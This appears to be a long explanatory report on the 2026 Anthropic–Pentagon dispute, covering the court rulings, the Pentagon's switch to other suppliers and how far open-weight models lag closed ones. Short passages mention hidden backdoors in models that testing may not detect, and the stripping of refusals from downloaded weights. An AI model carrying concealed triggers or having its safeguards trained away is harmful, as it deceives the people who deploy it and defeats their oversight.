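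Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, compared the case with Apple's refusal in San Bernardino. He argued that Microsoft had shown a further kind of power, because it provided the infrastructure for the surveillance and could shut it down. He also warned that if such shutdowns became common, security agencies might stop relying on private companies, especially foreign ones. So far, the Israeli defence ministry has instead moved work from Microsoft to two other American companies, whose contract reportedly forbids them to do what Microsoft did.

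## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude

In 2026, the Pentagon moved to replace Claude after Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within hours of banning Claude, the Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A few days later, it also formally declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the two sides were still in court in November.

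### What Claude did for the military

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified networks. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks. Staff used it through other companies' software, including Palantir's Maven. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

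Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence and helped staff identify possible targets during the war with Iran, but it was not connected to any system that could fire a weapon.

The most detailed public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military had its own version of Claude, with looser rules than ordinary customers get, and could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding.

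These two limits existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and it could not change or switch off a copy the military was running. In 2016, the iPhone's own security backed up Apple's refusal. Anthropic had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its promise, unless Claude's training led it to decline a task.

### The demand and the refusal

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its new AI platform for unclassified work. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon AI contract.

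Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in months of emails with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough when a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law predated what AI had made possible. An agency can legally buy Americans' location, browsing and financial records from data brokers, as Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* explains, and Anthropic feared that AI would make such data far more powerful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

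After American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in early January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called this a routine question, but Palantir and the Pentagon thought it might be a threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael worrying about what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". He said the Pentagon's leaders then realised that they depended on one AI supplier and had no alternative.

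That was a real weakness, whatever Anthropic had meant by its question. Lin, apparently describing the same incident, found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to how it had used Claude. But a military that relies on one company's software in combat needs a second supplier even if the first never objects.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

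Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

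### What OpenAI accepted

That night, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to run the company's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Semafor reported that he said OpenAI also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the agreement included both principles. If so, the Pentagon had agreed to the same limits it was punishing Anthropic for requesting.

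The terms were not the same, however:

| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI first accepted |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | An explicit ban on collecting their public information in bulk, including data bought from brokers | A limit on "unconstrained" collection of private information, with no explicit ban on collecting public information |
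| Autonomous weapons | A ban on using Claude for them | A provision that critics feared the Pentagon could change at will |
| Safeguards in the software | Monitoring that could not block a request, plus the model's training | OpenAI keeps full discretion over its own safeguards |

The surveillance terms differed most. OpenAI told Axios that the military could use public information only for authorised national security missions, under strict oversight. Those terms protect Americans only as far as current law does, and Anthropic thought that law was out of date. Altman admitted he worried about a later dispute with the Pentagon over what was legal. He also called the blacklisting of Anthropic "a very bad decision".

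After protests from the public and its own staff, OpenAI soon added to its agreement what Scientific American described as the same surveillance limits Anthropic had advocated. The magazine did not give the wording, so OpenAI may still have accepted less than Anthropic wanted, especially on data from brokers. But the Pentagon was evidently willing to put some limits on surveillance into a contract. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, still resigned on 7 March over surveillance without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation.

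People familiar with OpenAI's thinking told Semafor that the company could accept so few contractual limits because it had already built many safeguards into its models. Reed, who wrote the article, thought Anthropic could have done the same, since the Pentagon did not seem to mind such safeguards. That advice looks worse now, because in September two appeals judges counted Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason to uphold Anthropic's exclusion.

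### How long the replacement took

On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Some people in the industry expected the removal to take much longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times.

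A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but staff had built much of their work around Claude. Maven used prompts and automated workflows that programmers had written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers risked losing agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Each new product also needed a security review before it could run on a classified network, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

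Staff also had to learn how the new models behaved. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and experienced users had learned to spot Claude's. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for those and miss the new models' mistakes.

Many of them did not want to switch. One contractor told Reuters that career IT staff hated the order because they had finally persuaded military users to trust AI. Some employees delayed on purpose. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. An official said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but that some were now using Excel to do by hand what Claude had done for them.

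The Pentagon meanwhile found more suppliers, announcing agreements on 1 May with eight companies to put their AI on its secret and most highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, which makes the Grok models.

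Not all eight agreements provided a replacement for Claude. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle mainly supply the computing infrastructure on which other companies' models run, while Nvidia and Reflection offered open models. Some companies were still settling the details of their contracts, and the Pentagon did not announce a start date or a price. But Michael now had alternatives to Claude, which he had lacked in January. He told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

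Michael estimated that by 10 September, nine days after the 180 days ran out, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven had switched months earlier and that Michael expected to finish by the end of September. The whole move would then take about seven months, slightly longer than Trump had allowed and much less time than Saunders had predicted.

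The 90 percent figure is a rough one from Michael, an official who wanted the move to look like a success. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10 percent may have been the hardest. His statement about Maven is more informative, because people had expected Maven to be among the hardest systems to convert.

Anthropic made the change easier by objecting to two uses and never trying to withdraw Claude from the rest. The military could keep using it, even during a war, while it tested replacements. A supplier that cut off its customer at once, as Microsoft did with part of the Israeli defence ministry, would have caused much more disruption.

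### Whether the substitutes were as good

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. In the early months of the ban, people who worked with the systems had told Reuters the opposite. The contractor who described IT staff's anger called Claude "the best" and said Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

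Both statements could have been true at the time, because the companies released better models in the months between them. But neither speaker offered a test, and Michael was defending his own policy while the contractor was speaking for people who did not want to change their tools.

Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the difference mostly on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude might have been nearly as slow there, so the comparison shows how far the platform lagged behind commercial ones but is weak evidence of which model is best.

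### The NSA and Mythos

Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's product for cybersecurity work. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with unusual skill in cybersecurity, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work before any general release. It briefed officials across the government and gave some agencies access. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the NSA began deploying the model that month, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

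The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's Defense Department, was reportedly adopting Anthropic's newest model a few weeks after he declared the company's products a security risk. On the day the Pentagon announced its eight other suppliers, Breaking Defense also noted reports that the NSA was using Mythos despite the ban.

DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June, in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, that parts of the NSA had lost this access. The dispute may not have been the only cause, because Anthropic had suspended its top models earlier that month after a US export control order.

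The Pentagon could give up Claude because other models could also summarise reports and search data. The NSA's interest in Mythos suggests that, at least in the spring, the agency did not think any other available model was as good at cybersecurity. That advantage may have been temporary, since a rival could release a better model.

### Why the alternatives did not end the dispute

In 2016, the government said it needed Apple's help to open the phone, and its legal claim ended when an outside supplier opened it. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic did not rest on such a need. Hegseth had told Amodei before the ban that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI agreed to replace Claude on the day of the ban.

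Having other suppliers weakened one of Hegseth's two threats and made the other easier to carry out. To use the Defense Production Act, he would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with his remark about other vendors. Once the Pentagon had OpenAI, it had less reason to compel Anthropic's cooperation and could more easily exclude the company through the designation.

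The Pentagon could have let its contract with Anthropic lapse. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The legal blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used supply chain law over ordinary procurement channels.

The government had a practical reason to do more than end the Pentagon's own agreement with Anthropic. Defence contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, and ending that agreement would not have removed Claude from them. A supply-chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's technology out of its sensitive systems even when another company supplies it.

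Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went well beyond that. Under it, a cleaning company with a Pentagon contract would have had to stop using Claude for its invoices. Lin found that nothing in the law Hegseth first cited allowed this. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The ban on all dealings with contractors was in force for four weeks, until Lin suspended it on 26 March.

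### The California ruling

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 concern about attacks on military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
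| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons for the first designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain a backdoor. In court, the government backed away from most of these claims. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military was running it. The model cannot change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

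Lin thought the government's own behaviour contradicted the remaining claim, that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential a few days before he declared it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government then began discussing how to use Mythos.

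Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Hegseth had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, exceeded his powers under Section 3252 and acted without a reasonable basis. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

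Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, agreed with her. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), he criticised officials for making "flimsy allegations" against a business and attacking it on social media.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

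### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some sympathy for the Pentagon on 8 April, when it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, called the decision a victory for military readiness. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, he said that operational control belonged to the military's leaders, "not a tech company".

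The D.C. Circuit issued the final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He wrote that Anthropic admits it trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

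Lin had thought the same evidence showed less. In one such incident she discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the agency thought the refusals were deliberate.

The wording of the two laws helps explain the different results. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to an American company with a top secret clearance. Section 4713 covers "any person", but the person must do something the law describes, and the appeals judges disagreed about what counts.

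CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, describes the judges' disagreement. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that builds refusals into its product is manipulating the product to deny its use, whatever the company's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, concluded from the law's wording and history that Congress meant to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract.

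Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. This is a serious problem with the ruling because most software comes with terms of use, and every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI kept full discretion over its safeguards. The majority's argument would let the Pentagon exclude any of these companies after a similar dispute.

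Katsas's concern that an AI model could stop working during an operation is still legitimate. But a second supplier reduces that danger without any designation, and both laws required Hegseth to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the government's records about which alternatives Hegseth had considered.

### Whether the Pentagon punished speech

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's answer. He wrote that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. In his account, the Pentagon acted only after Amodei refused the "all lawful uses" term. He concluded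 that the dispute was about a contract, so the First Amendment did not protect Anthropic. Henderson did not reach this question, because she thought the law had never authorised the designation.

Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same dates. For two years, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits and praised its work. The private negotiations were polite, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement.

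The dates alone don't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its publicity, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The 24 February meeting supports Katsas's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation there and tied it directly to the contract term. But Lin was right that Michael's memorandum treated Anthropic's publicity as part of the risk, and a company's comments to the press are not evidence of whether its software is safe. The refusal probably caused the break, and anger at Anthropic's public stance probably made the penalty harsher.

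After both rulings, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but it could not enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

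In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing that month.

### Comparisons with Apple

Commentators compared Anthropic with Apple from the start. Just after the ban, Semafor suggested that the dispute would probably pass and that people would remember Anthropic as principled, as they did Apple after it refused to unlock the San Bernardino phone. It added that this might even help Anthropic sell to businesses. Reed's own view in the same article was harsher. He called Anthropic's trouble "a self-inflicted wound", because the law already stops the military from spying on Americans and Anthropic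 did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He thought the company could have explained Claude's weaknesses to the Pentagon much as a manufacturer explains the limits of a fighter jet.

Reed was right about Anthropic's position on weapons, which was mainly a judgment about reliability. But a manual is only advice, and Anthropic wanted a binding promise. His argument about surveillance doesn't address Anthropic's concern, which was data that the government can already obtain legally. An "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed surveillance using that data.

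Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is the closest parallel to the Apple case. He proposed forcing a company to supply something it thought dangerous, as the FBI had tried to do in 2016. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the law would let him.

The comparison with Apple works less well for what happened next. Apple kept selling iPhones after the FBI found another way in, and the government had no contract with Apple that it could cancel over the refusal. Anthropic was a supplier, so the Pentagon could both replace and exclude it. Seven months after Amodei's refusal, the military had moved most of its classified work to other companies, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation.

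## Open-weight models as a substitute for a refusing developer

Every company that replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon had to agree to supply it. The Pentagon can use an open-weight model without such an agreement, because the model's maker has already published it for anyone to download. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, a few days after the ban on Claude, that the Pentagon had "plenty of options". They wrote that it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it could use even if no big technology company would supply it with AI.

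They were about half right. Open models could have done much of the military's routine reading and writing, but the American ones were well behind Claude in March, and the Pentagon seems to have replaced Claude with other closed models.

### What a copy of the weights is good for

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret, which is why people call those models closed. Other developers publish their models' weights.

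A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how a developer can watch for misuse, block particular users, improve safeguards or withdraw a model while it is closed, but permanently loses all of these options once people have downloaded the weights. People who have the weights can also often train away the model's built-in refusals.

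Anthropic had little control over the Pentagon's copy of Claude either, but the Pentagon needed a contract to get it, and Anthropic could decline to supply the next version. A government can get a published model without negotiating with its developer.

Some developers attach conditions to their open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists Google's Gemma 4 as open with restrictions on use and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open without restrictions. A developer could sue a government that broke its licence, but it would first have to discover the breach on a classified network.

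The D.C. Circuit's complaint about Claude's built-in restrictions would also be much weaker, since the Pentagon would be free to change the model.

### What a government still needs

The largest open models need a lot of hardware. Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, the weights alone fill 1,100 gigabytes, more than any one AI chip in wide use can hold, so a model this size runs on several chips at once. Amazon tuned Ergo for its own chips, and according to the TechCrunch report that Slashdot quotes, it was unclear how easily customers could initially run it elsewhere.

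A military also needs that hardware inside its classified networks. The Pentagon could rent it from Amazon, Microsoft or Oracle, but it would again depend on a large company, this time for computing power. It would also need engineers to keep the model running, connect it to other software and fix it when it fails. A developer such as OpenAI does some of this work for its customers.

Security approval also takes time. On 16 June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI helped with the process. An open model whose maker took no part might take longer, because the Pentagon's own staff would have to answer every question about it.

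A downloaded model can be used indefinitely, but it won't improve unless its holder trains it further on new material. Building a successor from scratch is much harder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A government that wants better models must therefore rely on developers to keep publishing them, or pay someone to train its own.

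### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It gives each model a single score based on many tests of ability. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better. To decide this, it repeated the comparison many times on resampled test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons.

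On that measure, open models were four months behind on average. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag would have been six months under a stricter rule that required the open model's best estimate to be higher. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag had been about three months, so open models had fallen slightly further behind.

The newest figures are from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's level:

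| Model | Score | When a closed model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, from China | 337 | 93 days earlier |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 323 | 177 days earlier |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its maker, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until a better open model comes out. A government that relied on open models would get a sudden improvement every few months and slowly fall further behind in between.

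The true gap is probably larger than these figures. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because their developers put more effort into doing well on public ones. The LessWrong forum analysis *how far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Ergo, it would be closer to a year behind than six months. But the correction may be too large, because people running secret tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly.

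Closed developers also have stronger models they have not released, and neither Epoch AI nor Raschka counts those. This omission matters less here because a customer whose supplier refuses loses only the models the supplier would have sold it.

### Where a few months matter

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap as one number, because a single number hides which abilities the open models lack. Whether a military could use an open model in place of a refusing developer's model depends heavily on the job.

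An older model is often good enough for summarising documents. An intelligence report's contents don't change over time, and the report is no less useful because a rival's model could have summarised it slightly better. The Pentagon also already tolerates delays, since its closed models have to wait for approval too.

Longer jobs show more of a difference. Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, with length defined by how long a person would need. It estimated that open models trail by 4.4 months, and that the tasks closed models can manage double in length every 5.5 months. The closed models' advantage is then:

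2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the best closed model can manage tasks that take a person 12 hours, the best open one should manage tasks of about seven. Mozilla concludes that either kind is adequate for work that takes less than eight hours. That is too generous, because METR's usual figure is the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Mozilla also has a long-standing interest in promoting open software. Still, much of what the military did with Claude would take a person well under a day.

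Finding software flaws is different because it is a race. A flaw is valuable to a spy agency until someone else finds it and the maker fixes it. Whoever has the better model can search first, and a rival who starts months later finds only what is left. The NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos in the spring despite the ban, and Mythos's main attraction was finding flaws.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes the advantage of early access to Mythos, which trusted defenders used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills from the Chinese company Z.ai, became available about five months after Mythos. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its limited release was worthwhile, but other organisations have measured a similar gap.

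AISI tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short security tasks and found it about equal to the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker because it has fewer networks than tasks, but the result fits Mozilla's finding that open models lag on longer tasks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

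The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the model equal in security work to a closed model from February, and in general ability to one from December 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

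A model that is six months behind can still do a great deal. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing, using flaws that Mozilla had fixed publicly but not yet on users' computers. So an agency with only open models could still exploit flaws like these, but it would be slow to find new ones in software that others had already searched with better models.

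### Which open models the US military can use

The most capable open models are Chinese, and the Pentagon cannot realistically depend on them. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual US law on defence policy, requires the Pentagon to keep the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI off its systems. In *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*, Capelouto and Gold (2026) describe Western governments that can't or don't want to use Chinese models.

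Part of the security worry is hidden behaviour. A model on an isolated network cannot send data to its maker, but somebody could have trained it to give bad answers in particular circumstances, and testing cannot reliably rule that out. Emil Michael raised the possibility of a backdoor in Claude, even though an American company with a security clearance built it. The Pentagon could hardly worry about that and then trust a Chinese model. Section 3252, the supply chain law that Judge Rita Lin would not apply to Anthropic, concerns adversaries, and a Chinese supplier fits that description much better than Anthropic does.

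This leaves American models and those of allies such as France. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. The chip company Nvidia makes the Nemotron family of open models. In October 2026, Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, one day after Meta released Muse Spark Open. Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that, by the companies' own figures, both models trailed the top Chinese models on a common test of computer tasks. Ergo followed in December.

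Amazon (2026) published a comparison of these models when it launched Ergo. Higher scores are better:

| Model | Office work | Automating office processes | Programming | Very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo (Amazon, open) | 86.2 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 20.5 |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta, open) | 86.3 | 49.7 | 56.6 | 1.2 |
| Beam (Reflection, open) | 81.9 | 48.5 | 42.0 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia, open) | 78.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
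| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, closed, April 2026) | 83.3 | 47.3 | 69.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, closed) | 87.5 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 44.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, closed) | 90.8 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 60.1 |

All the models do well at office work, and the best open ones are about as good as GPT-6 Astra. On very long tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeds about three times as often as Ergo, and the other three American open models almost never succeed. Still, a government that had to fall back on Ergo in December would have had a model that did better in every column than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

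Amazon was promoting Ergo and ran most of these tests itself. Only the scores for automating office processes come from an independent leaderboard. Those scores confirm that Ergo is strong and Nemotron is weak. Without them, Nemotron's poor results might have been explained by Amazon's test set-up.

The two companies that agreed in May to put open models on the Pentagon's classified networks, Nvidia and Reflection, have the two weakest American models in the table. Amazon Web Services also signed one of the May agreements, but mainly as a supplier of computing infrastructure, and Ergo came out seven months later. Neither Amazon nor the Pentagon appears to have said whether the military will use Ergo.

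### Permission and use

The May agreements are weak evidence that the military uses open models, because Reflection had not released any model when the Pentagon approved it. The company showed Beam to the public five months later, when it already had deals with several US agencies (Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The Pentagon may have approved Reflection early to encourage an American alternative to the Chinese models.

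In June, Palantir announced a product that lets US agencies run and control Nemotron models on their own systems (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). Palantir is already in many classified systems, so this is a plausible way for open models to reach those systems. Edwards does not report that any agency has accepted the offer.

The models people at the Pentagon talk about using are closed. Michael praised ChatGPT and Grok in September, and GenAI.mil offered both, along with Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

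This is hard to reconcile with Sanders and Schneier's claim in March that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, none of which they named. Two months later, Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. The two statements may refer to different things. Military laboratories and contractors could easily have been running dozens of small open models for narrow jobs such as sorting images or translating text, while the department's leaders had only just begun to look for one that could replace Claude. Some use may also be secret. But nobody has publicly named an open model that took over any of Claude's classified work.

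### Whether the Pentagon would have had options

The events of 2026 did not directly test Sanders and Schneier's argument, which imagined that every large technology company had refused. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the ban. The Pentagon could choose between open-weight and closed models, so its choice of closed models shows that it preferred them, but not that it needed them.

Sanders and Schneier also argued more broadly that AI models have become similar. They noted that users prefer the best company's model to the second, third or even tenth best only about six times out of ten. That is a fair measure of which answers people prefer in a chat, and Amazon's figures for office work are consistent with it. But it is a poor guide to long tasks, where Amazon found very large differences between models that score almost the same on office work.

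Their argument was weaker in March than it would be now, because Ergo, Beam and Muse Spark Open did not exist yet. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 141, about 14 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The margin of error is wide, but even at the top of its range gpt-oss-120b would have been 7 points behind. OpenAI's closed model o3-mini had reached about the same level as gpt-oss-120b in January 2025, so an office that switched from Claude in March 2026 would have been using a model more than a year behind, from before AI models could do much work on their own. The best Chinese open model was only 7 points behind Claude, which shows how much the Pentagon gives up by ruling out Chinese suppliers.

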